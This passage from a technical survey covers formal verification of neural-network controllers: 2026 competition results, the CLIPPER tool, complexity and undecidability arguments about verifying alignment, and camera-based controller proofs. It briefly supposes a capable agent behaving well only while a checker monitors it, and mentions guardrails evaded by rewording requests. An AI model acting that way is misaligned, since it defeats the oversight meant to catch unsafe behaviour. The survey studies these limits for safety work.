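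The remaining task is to prove that the network chooses an allowed action in every state of the envelope's invariant. This is open-loop verification, which did not establish safety for ACAS Xu because it leaves out how the environment responds to the network's actions. Here the proof about the envelope covers that response, including the motion between decisions. If developers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the open-loop check.

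Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore break each polynomial condition into approximate linear queries for an existing verifier, and use exact reasoning where the approximation is inconclusive. For networks made of linear pieces, the method is sound and complete.

They applied it to vertical collision avoidance for aircraft, where the 2026 competition proofs described earlier cover only ten seconds. In some scenarios they proved the networks safe for unlimited time, and in others they found every region of states where the network chooses an action outside the envelope. This was possible because other researchers had already worked out which climbs and descents are safe. An agent that writes software or sends emails would also need an envelope, but its rules are much less clear.

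## How large a closed loop can be verified in 2026

The computation condition can hold only for problems that verifiers can finish. The best public evidence of which problems those are comes from the yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems on the same hardware. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

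### The 2026 competition

The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove the specification in six of the problems. "Undecided" means the tool finished without an answer, and a dash means it reported no result. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the network acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its times aren't comparable.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
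|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, staying in a safe region | 4 | 300 | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Undecided | – | Undecided |

The quadrotor is the largest system for which any tool finished a proof. The network must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Positions and velocities start anywhere within 0.4 of zero, while angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CORA finished the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour because it had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when positions and velocities started within 0.004 of zero, which shrinks the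 initial set to a trillionth of its original volume. Simulations gave no sign of a fault in the network, so the limit was the tool's precision.

Even CORA's proof covers only 50 decisions and only altitude, so the drone could drift sideways without violating the specification. Li and colleagues tried to prove that a 12-variable quadrotor stays stable for unlimited time, but failed.

The airplane problem also has 12 state variables, but three tools each settled it in under seven seconds. Its specification is false, so a tool only has to find one trajectory that violates it.

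No tool has solved spacecraft docking, although it has only four state variables and linear dynamics. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. At one corner of the initial set, its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved an easier version with half the range of initial velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear formula for the limit. The formula is probably not the only cause, because CORA's reachable sets grew out of control while the simulated trajectories looked stable.

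In the cart-pole problem, the network makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. From the eighth second on, it must keep the cart's position and the pole's angle within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after the initial range of each of the four variables was cut to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the initial set's volume.

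None of the tools is best on every problem. CORA could not decide one of the double pendulum problems, which CROWN-Reach proved in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes. JuliaReach had needed 40 minutes for the same proof a year earlier, before its developers rewrote part of the program. The four tools proved, refuted and left undecided essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025.

### One graph for the network and its environment

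CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, represents the whole loop as a single graph. Each time step contains a copy of the network and a node for each nonlinear function in the environment's equations. CLIPPER propagates linear bounds through both, so the final bound is a linear function of the initial state and the disturbances. It uses these joint bounds only where enclosing the state in a new box after every step gives bounds that are too loose.

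CLIPPER bounds a nonlinear function with planes. It starts from the grid enclosures that OvertPoly uses, chooses a slope, and shifts a plane with that slope until it lies below all the grid's lower limits or above all its upper limits. Any slope gives a sound bound. In the earlier example of air resistance, the lines 0.5v − 0.0625 and v − 0.25 both lie below v². Which one gives the tighter final result depends on how the later steps use v², so CLIPPER adjusts the slopes by gradient descent.

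If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can split a neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the initial set, using 96 pieces each time. Allowing splits at later steps made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

On 12 problems from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not. The paper counts these ten problems as solved. On the same count, CORA solved eight, including five proofs, one fewer than CLIPPER. CORA was also faster on the three problems with turning vehicles. CLIPPER had a much larger advantage over tools based on mixed-integer programming, running between 3.5 and about 1,000 times faster on the four problems that those tools could handle. For the unicycle, it took 79 seconds,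 compared with 66 minutes for OvertPoly and four and a half hours for the older OVERT verifier.

All of these tests used discrete-time versions of the problems, which treat every rate of change as constant during a step. This simplifies the analysis but changes the system. In TORA, for example, a frictionless spring holds the cart, so without control the cart's oscillation should stay the same size. In the discrete version, each step of h seconds multiplies that size by √(1 + h²), so with half-second steps the oscillation roughly triples in ten steps. This probably explains why two TORA specifications that hold in continuous time are false in the discrete version.

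In the competition, the specification for a single pendulum also changes from true to false when immrax lets the same network act continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. A discrete-time proof therefore establishes nothing about the continuous system without a separate argument. The discrete version is not always easier to verify, either. No tool solved the discrete quadrotor, although CORA can prove the continuous one.

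One of CLIPPER's six proofs, the one for TORA, doesn't match the published description. The specification requires all the TORA variables to stay between −2 and 2, and the paper gives a step of one second. With that step, a cart at 0.65 with a velocity of −0.65 would be near −2.6 after three steps, whatever the network did, so the experiments presumably used a smaller step.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems, because most of the error came from bounding the environment. The first pass left only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's network undecided, meaning their inputs could be positive or negative.

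Akinwande and colleagues also analyzed an emergency braking system that uses images. Its state is only the car's speed and distance from a stopped obstacle. One network generates a camera image from the distance and four noise variables, and another uses the image to decide how hard to brake. Other researchers had divided the states into 10,000 cells and could not decide 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, and the experiments took 120 hours of GPU time. But a short calculation that ignores the network settles 1,105 of those 1,116, because drag alone slows the car enough in those cells. Analyzing the network settled only the other 11.

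### Why a loop costs more than a single pass

Open-loop verifiers can handle far larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all of the network's 18 properties, which concern whether small changes to an image can alter the classification. Some allow one pixel value to change, and others allow all 150,528.

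The quadrotor's network has about 9,300 parameters. Fifty copies of it, one for each decision, have fewer than half a million parameters, roughly 1/300 as many as VGGNet16. The number of parameters therefore doesn't explain why the loop is harder to verify.

One reason is that a classifier can be verified even with loose bounds on its scores if the correct class leads by a wide margin. In a closed loop, the bounds on one action determine the set of states for the next decision, so any slack widens the input to the next copy of the network. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools fail on the cart-pole problem, which involves frequent decisions.

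The size of the initial set matters for the same reason. A closed-loop proof has to cover a whole region of starting states, whereas an image property covers only small changes to one picture. A wider region leaves more neurons undecided and makes linear approximations of the environment less accurate. JuliaReach on the quadrotor and CORA on the cart-pole both succeeded once the region was smaller.

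Extra state variables add a lot of computation mainly when the verifier has to split their ranges. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting ranges into 1,024 parts, with only six of the 12 variables uncertain at the start. If the other six were also uncertain and each of their ranges had to be halved once, there would be 65,536 parts. At the same rate, the proof would take about 62 hours instead of one.

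Nonlinear equations add error at every step even if the network is tiny. The unicycle's equations multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading. Akinwande and colleagues bounded these products in two ways. Breaking each product into simple operations gave a reachable set about a third as large as the one from CLIPPER's usual method, but took seven times as long.

The number of undecided neurons matters more than the total number. A small change in position or speed may leave nearly every neuron in a controller fixed. If the controller uses camera images, the same change can affect thousands of inputs and may leave far more neurons undecided.

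Even in the open-loop competition, a completed check can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make verification easier by changing the network. The competition tests this with a navigation task, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. It uses two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states. They trained the other on sets of states, so that each update to its weights depends on everything the network might do across a set.

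| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds, 640 parts | 22 seconds, 25 parts |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 seconds |

CORA verifies the second network 180 times faster than the first, although both have the same number of neurons. Training on sets probably favours policies whose actions change little between nearby states, which keeps the reachable sets small. Training for the verifier's bounds had a similar effect on the stability proofs in the previous section.

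Such training can make a network worse at its task. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that Kaulen trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to be easy to verify. When the proof had to cover changes of up to 2/255 of each pixel's range, the network classified 84 per cent of the original images correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer for 66 per cent. When the tolerance was four times as large, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

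At the smaller tolerance, a wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85 per cent, but the verifier could prove the answer for only 60 per cent of the images. This was because the share of checks that reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds rose from 7 to 14 per cent. Developers who want accuracy will tend to choose the larger network, even though they can prove less about it.

### Replacing the network with a tree or a program

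Developers can train a simpler policy to imitate the trained network, which is called distillation, and verify the simpler policy instead. This policy is often a decision tree, which tests a series of conditions such as "x is above 0.5" and assigns an action to each combination of results. The action is fixed within each branch, so the verifier has no neurons to bound.

In the original small loop, the network adds −0.5 ReLU(x) to the state x. A tree with three branches could imitate it by using the average action over each range:

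| Range of x | Network's action | Tree's action | Next state with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 to 0.375 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.25 to −0.5 | −0.375 | 0.125 to 0.625 |

The last column proves, using only addition, that x never leaves [−1, 1]. But the tree performs worse than the network. If x starts at 0.01, the network moves it to 0.005. The tree moves it to −0.115, out of the goal region, which extends 0.1 on either side of zero. x then stays there because the tree does nothing when x is negative. The tree still meets the first grade of guarantee, but it fails the second from a start where the network succeeded.

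More branches would reduce the error, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables the action depends on, as the number of cells in a grid does. A short program can do better when the policy follows a simple rule. Here, the program "if x is positive, subtract half of it; otherwise do nothing" reproduces the network exactly. Distillation therefore works well when a policy has a short description in terms of a few variables. Developers often use a large network because they know of no such description, for example when the input is an image or a page of text.

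The proof covers only the tree or program. If developers deploy the original network because it performs better, the identity condition fails.

### The gap to large models

Many language models have more than ten billion parameters. A model with ten billion is about 70 times as large as VGGNet16 and nearly 500,000 times as large as the TORA network with 300 neurons, which has about 21,000 parameters. Three tools finished a closed-loop proof for that network.

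These ratios don't measure how hard such a model would be to verify. In the open-loop competition, several tools settled every property of a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another problem is to determine whether a Lyapunov function decreases for a simulated drone. Ladner and colleagues list its network as having just 275 parameters, yet only two tools proved any of its properties, while four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 for VGGNet16. No tool proved any property of a set of traffic sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45.

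Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons are undecided, without changing its outputs. Architecture also affects difficulty, since the transformers behind large language models contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

The past rate of progress is also a poor guide to future progress. Closed-loop results barely changed in a year, but Vibecheck, a verifier that two developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, took second place in the 2026 open-loop competition. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. If AI systems can write verifiers this well, the tools may improve much faster than they have so far.

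Faster tools would still need a well-defined problem. To forecast whether a large model could be verified, researchers would have to estimate how many neurons stay undecided, how many state variables matter, how wide the set of starting states is and how many decisions the proof must cover. For a drone, engineers can read most of these from the equations of motion. For an agent that writes software or answers email, nobody has a comparable list of state variables.

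## What complexity theory says about verifying alignment

The proof times in the previous section depend on the tools of 2026, whereas complexity theory concerns how much time or memory any possible algorithm would need as a problem grows. Several papers use such results, along with proofs that no algorithm can solve certain problems at all, to argue that nobody can verify alignment. The classical theorems behind these arguments are not in doubt, but their implications for alignment are less clear, because they concern a checker that has to work for every system and a developer needs a proof about only one.

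### A logic puzzle inside a ReLU network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. One example is whether a set of switches can each be turned on (1) or off (0) so that they satisfy a list of rules such as "a is on, or b is on, or c is off". The certificate is a setting that satisfies every rule, which is quick to check even though finding it may take a long search. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

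In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too. One way to see why it is so hard is to translate the puzzle into a network with one ReLU for each rule and one for each switch. The rule above becomes

ReLU(c − a − b).

This equals 1 if a and b are off and c is on, which is the only setting that breaks the rule. It equals 0 for the other seven settings.

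The network also accepts numbers between 0 and 1, so setting every switch to 0.5 would otherwise satisfy all the rules. To exclude such answers, the network adds the term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each switch x. This term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all the terms, none of which is negative, so it is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that proves the output is always above zero has proved that the puzzle has no solution.

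A puzzle with 50 switches and 200 rules needs only 250 ReLUs, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has.

Feeding a network's output back into it can make verification harder still. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even networks with at most four neurons per layer can carry out any computation if they run repeatedly on their own output. Verification moves from NP to NEXP as the time limit grows, and certificates in NEXP can be exponentially long. Verification is undecidable without a time limit, as Hosseini and colleagues also found for agents with memory.

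### Transformers and very long inputs

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind called a unique-hard-attention transformer. Each of its attention steps copies information from the one position with the highest score, whereas a language model would take a weighted average over many positions.

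Deciding whether a transformer that answers yes or no will answer yes to at least one input is provably EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory exponential in the size of the problem, n, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Under standard assumptions, solving them takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Checking whether two such transformers agree on every input is equally hard.

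The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a grid with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows, where neighbouring tiles must match. A text lists the tiles row by row, each with its column number. A small transformer can check this text by comparing each tile with the previous one and with the most recent tile with the same column number, which is its neighbour in the row before. A column number needs only N binary digits, so the transformer stays small even when the shortest correct text is enormous. Related puzzles give transformers of size polynomial in n that accept only texts of at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ symbols.

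Small changes to the architecture can change the problem's complexity. If every attention step looks backwards and breaks ties by choosing the earliest match instead of the latest, the problem is in NEXP, probably because the transformer can no longer find the previous row.

The result holds even if the transformer computes with a fixed number of digits, but only if inputs can be any length. With a fixed maximum length, the problem is in NP, because any input that gets a "yes" is a certificate that can be checked by running the transformer once. The result doesn't automatically apply to the softmax attention that language models use. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the question open for fixed-precision softmax transformers, although they cite a proof by Sälzer and colleagues that transformers mixing both kinds of attention are NEXP-hard to verify.

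### The argument from Rice's theorem

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that alignment itself is undecidable. They assume that people have already written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. This grants the specification condition. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. An AI system is a computer program, and the verifier must be able to handle any program.
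2. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. This depends only on the program's behaviour, not on how somebody wrote it.
3. Some programs are aligned in this sense and others are not, so the property is non-trivial.
4. By Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of its behaviour.
5. Therefore no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned.

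Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to safety, using the example of a program that must never open a safe. The program simulates a second program and opens the safe only if the second program stops. The first program is therefore safe exactly when the second runs forever. A checker that recognized every safe program could also be used to recognize every program that never stops, which is impossible.

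For a prohibition like this one, the limit applies only to proofs of safety, because running the program long enough will reveal any violation. But if the requirement is to answer every request eventually, Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can recognize exactly the programs that comply, or exactly those that don't. Without a time limit, certifying that an agent completes its tasks is therefore harder in general than certifying that it avoids a forbidden action.

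### What the newer impossibility papers add

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. Being in coNP means that every "no" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, which here is an unsafe input. For ReLU networks and perfect safety, this is the result by Katz and colleagues, except that the question is whether every input is safe rather than whether an unsafe one exists. Yao assumes that the verifier must give a worst-case guarantee and that the system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a chosen set of inputs. The difficulty comes from small networks that encode enormous tables. Flexibility alone doesn't make a system hard to check, since a lookup table is just as flexible and a verifier can read every row.

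Agarwal published a similar pair of results in 2026. According to Großmann, the results show that deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds for all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems, which can run any program. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations generally can't certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs.

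Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limits on verifying alignment remain even when machines are finite. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures, so no general method can certify safety across all finite machines at once. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite machine, though checking it may take far too long. The paper also argues that no algorithm can always tell whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This second argument assumes a Turing-complete system with open-ended freedom to rewrite itself.

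The best-publicized result came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which announced in June 2026 a mathematical proof that conventional security methods can never make AI completely secure (NIST, 2026). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof, which is based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It concerns guardrails, which block prompts that violate a policy, and concludes that for any policy, some harmful prompts will evade it.

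Vassilev's theorem is much weaker than that conclusion. It shows that for any checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot prove. The statement has the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". If a checker could prove such a statement for a large n, a short program could search for the proof and then print the prompt, which would make the statement false. The incompleteness proof is sound, but a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it.

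A one-line program can perfectly enforce a policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb". The theorem still applies, because some facts about the shortest programs remain unprovable, but no forbidden prompt gets through. Another version of the theorem covers limited context lengths, but its proof counts a case in which the checker fails to prove a false statement, which is not a mistake.

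Real guardrails fail, mainly because people can disguise a harmful request by wording it in many different ways. Vassilev describes many such attacks, and they are better support than the theorem for NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating guardrails.

### A deployed model is finite

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A deployed language model has fixed weights, finite precision and a maximum context length, so one pass has finitely many possible inputs. A verifier could in principle try them all, so the question is decidable. Melo and colleagues make this point and add that trying every input would be intractable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of a million, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

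Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete rely on idealized transformers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) scales the attention scores with input length and uses perfectly sharp thresholds. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) mentions only one such proof in which a single transformer handles inputs of every length. That transformer is exponentially slower than the computer it simulates, and it needs more digits of precision the longer it runs.

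An agent, however, runs its model many times. It may also store files and execute code, in which case it can carry out any computation that its computer can. Melo and colleagues warn that even if each run of the model is guaranteed to end, the agent's loop may not be. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes the question decidable again, but answering it can still be infeasible.

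A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some programs of that size. For 100 bits, a checker that takes a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years.

Limiting the program's running time doesn't allow a shortcut either. A program allowed to run for T steps can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers well before the limit will be wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program for T steps. For an agent, the checker also has to cover every possible input and every response from the environment.

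### Worst cases and particular systems

A worst-case result shows that some systems are hard to verify, but not which ones. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) study C-RASP, a small programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Its programs count symbols and compare the totals, for instance to check that brackets balance. Whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one input is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every program. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless verified programs by translating them into a language for embedded systems and running an existing model checker. For each benchmark, finding a program from examples and verifying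 it took at most 300 seconds in total.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that hard cases, which can be constructed on purpose, rarely arose by chance. About 1.6 per cent of the programs eventually performed the forbidden action. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the violations among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none in programs of any length.

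This is only mildly reassuring for alignment, because trained agents are not random programs. A capable agent that could run the checker might deliberately behave well for as long as the checker monitors it. Hard cases can also arise without an adversary. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Proving that the program never opens the safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

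A single agent is also hard to verify if it runs any code its users send. To prove that it never performs a forbidden action, a verifier would have to cover every program a user might submit. Verifying that one agent then raises the same problem as verifying all programs, unless developers restrict what the code can do.

### Building the system together with its proof

Developers can choose what to build, so they don't have to verify arbitrary systems. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from a few components that have been proved aligned and combining them only in ways that provably preserve alignment. This produces an infinite family of systems that need no further verification.

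Their simplest example uses a judge to filter the outputs of a model that always halts. The judge inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output known to be acceptable. The combined system satisfies the judge for every input, whatever the model computes. But the judge has to run every time, and the guarantee is only as good as the judge. The guarantee also covers only single outputs, and in a loop, a series of individually acceptable actions can still lead to a bad outcome.

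Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one finite, halting system doesn't cover what that system becomes after it modifies itself, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate. The filter is a counterexample if the system cannot alter it, because the outputs will satisfy the judge however the model behind the filter changes, as long as the model still halts. If the system can rewrite the filter too, developers would need a new proof before each change takes effect. No algorithm can find such a proof for every safe change, but developers can refuse any change without one.

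Operating systems already work this way. The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs (eBPF programs) only if its built-in verifier can prove them safe. Pérez-Acle shows that such a verifier needs only a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must accept and no forbidden ones, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

A sound checker will reject some safe programs. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, only slightly longer than the checker, that the checker can never certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker never issues that certificate, so the program never opens the safe.

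The theorems rule out a universal checker that always gives the right answer for every program. They also make it very unlikely that any checker could be both fast and always right for every finite network. They still allow a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", or a proof about one carefully designed agent. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) takes the second approach for small neural controllers that move around a grid of symbols. No algorithm can determine in general how long the test inputs must be to show that two such agents always agree, so the paper extracts a simpler controller from the trained network and verifies that instead. It is still unknown whether an agent as capable as a large language model could be simple enough to verify this way, and impossibility theorems about arbitrary programs cannot settle the question.

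## How well the model matches the deployed system

A developer who has verified an agent still has to show that the proof applies to the deployed agent. The environment model must allow everything the real environment does (the model condition), and the deployed agent must be the one in the proof (the identity condition). A verifier cannot check either condition, because it works only with the model and network it is given.

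### Allowing for disturbances

In the small loop, the agent adds −0.5 ReLU(x) to the state x, and the proof shows that x never leaves [−1, 1]. The proof has no margin at the lower edge. At x = −1 the agent adds 0, so a disturbance of −0.001 that the model omits moves the state to −1.001.

The usual repair is to let a bounded disturbance change the state at every step of the model, as Akinwande and colleagues do for CLIPPER. Suppose the disturbance in the small loop lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Negative states can now fall by 0.01 per step, so the original specification is false. Every start of −0.5 or above still stays in the interval for 50 steps, but the repaired proof no longer covers the other half of the negative starts or an unlimited number of steps.

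A better agent can recover these. The earlier version with a second ReLU, whose action is −0.5x everywhere, keeps x in [−1, 1] forever under any disturbance of up to 0.5. However, disturbances make it harder to guarantee that the agent brings x within 0.1 of zero. With disturbances of up to 0.04, this can take six steps instead of the four needed without disturbance, and at 0.05 or more, no number of steps is enough for every starting point.

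Disturbances also make the computation larger, because each one adds an input to bound. A system with six state variables and 50 steps gains up to 300 inputs.

Lin and colleagues also treat sensing errors as disturbances. They point out that the bound can always be made wide enough to contain every error in deployment, but that this makes the analysis more conservative. In the original small loop, the agent could misjudge x by as much as 1 and still stay within [−1, 1], but a push of 0.001 is enough to break the proof. Engineers therefore need to know where errors enter as well as how large they are, which is hard to find out when the sensor is a camera.

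### Using a generator in place of the camera

Equations of motion give an aircraft's next position, but there is no equation for the image its camera will record there, which also depends on the light, the weather and the skid marks on the runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images.

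Their controller steers an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the wing. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers called latent variables, into an image. The latent variables account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading. The other part of the GAN, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies.

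Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which existing closed-loop methods can handle. To keep it small, Katz and colleagues shrank the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate the original. They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering in each. The proof shows that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. A separate analysis proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway if the initial heading error is reasonably small. That analysis left some cells undecided, where the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards.

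These theorems hold for generated images. They don't cover what the controller does after the real camera records an image that the generator cannot produce. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway.

Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image, to see how much the generator had missed. One generator they rejected drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it could have succeeded without covering any image of a dash. The test exposes such omissions, but only for conditions that appear in the training images. Even when the distance is small, the difference between the two images can still cause a different action, so the proof would have to cover every image within that distance of a generated one.

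### Larger images and tighter bounds

The taxiing analysis bounded the steering separately from the position, which loses the connection between them, and enclosed the result in grid cells after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both errors. They combined the equations of motion with the generator and controller, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. They also unrolled two or three steps into one large network, which avoids returning to the grid after each step. The region where the taxiing aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240. But analyzing two steps at a time took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for one step.

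The same paper introduced the emergency braking problem on which CLIPPER was later tested. The images are 32 by 32 grey pixels, and the generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers. When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe. When they analysed three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 others, and the rest stayed undecided.

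Slowing the controller from 20 to 10 decisions per second cut the undecided share from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent. The car moves further between decisions, so rounding its state to a grid cell matters less. The slower controller crashed from 1.7 per cent more cells, and a proof about it does not apply to the faster controller.

The braking proofs also allow for very little variation between images. The generator's four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each. All four would fall in that range in about one of every 250 million random draws.

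In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett proved 6,536 cells of this problem safe and found crashes in the remaining 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. They first searched each cell for crashes by simulation, then combined forward and backward analysis on the cells where simulation found none.

As with CLIPPER's results on this problem, many of the answers do not depend on the camera. A rough calculation shows that in about 3,770 of the safe cells, the car stops in time even if it never brakes. About 3,310 of the other cells contain a starting state from which the car cannot stop in time even with full braking. The images can therefore affect the answer in fewer than 3,000 of the 10,000 cells.

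### Learned world models

A world model is a network that learns to predict what an agent will observe. Geng and colleagues used one for closed-loop verification in 2025, but Akinwande and colleagues point out that the model produces only one image for each state and so leaves out changes in light or weather.

Their own world model takes physical conditions as inputs, so a proof can cover a stated range of them, whereas a range of GAN latent variables has no clear meaning. The model for colour images has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN it replaces. It also reproduces new images better, scoring 0.82 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the GAN.

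Akinwande and colleagues used this model to analyze a colour version of the braking problem, again at 32 by 32 pixels. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 cells were still unanalyzed.

The original controller uses attention to estimate distance. Attention is hard to bound, so the verified controller uses a small convolutional network instead. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one. As with distilled policies, the proof covers only the replacement.

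Whether the model matches the deployed system also remains open. The images come from a driving simulator, the equations of motion include no disturbances, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their world model to a real camera. The model is conservative in one respect, because it lets the light and weather change independently at every step. Real conditions change more slowly, so the proof also covers sequences that would hardly ever occur.

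A world model is more reliable for finding failures than for ruling them out, because engineers can check a suspected failure by replaying it on the real system. A proof covers too many cases to check this way, as would proofs based on the much larger world models of biology or society that some researchers propose.

### Deriving what the network must get right

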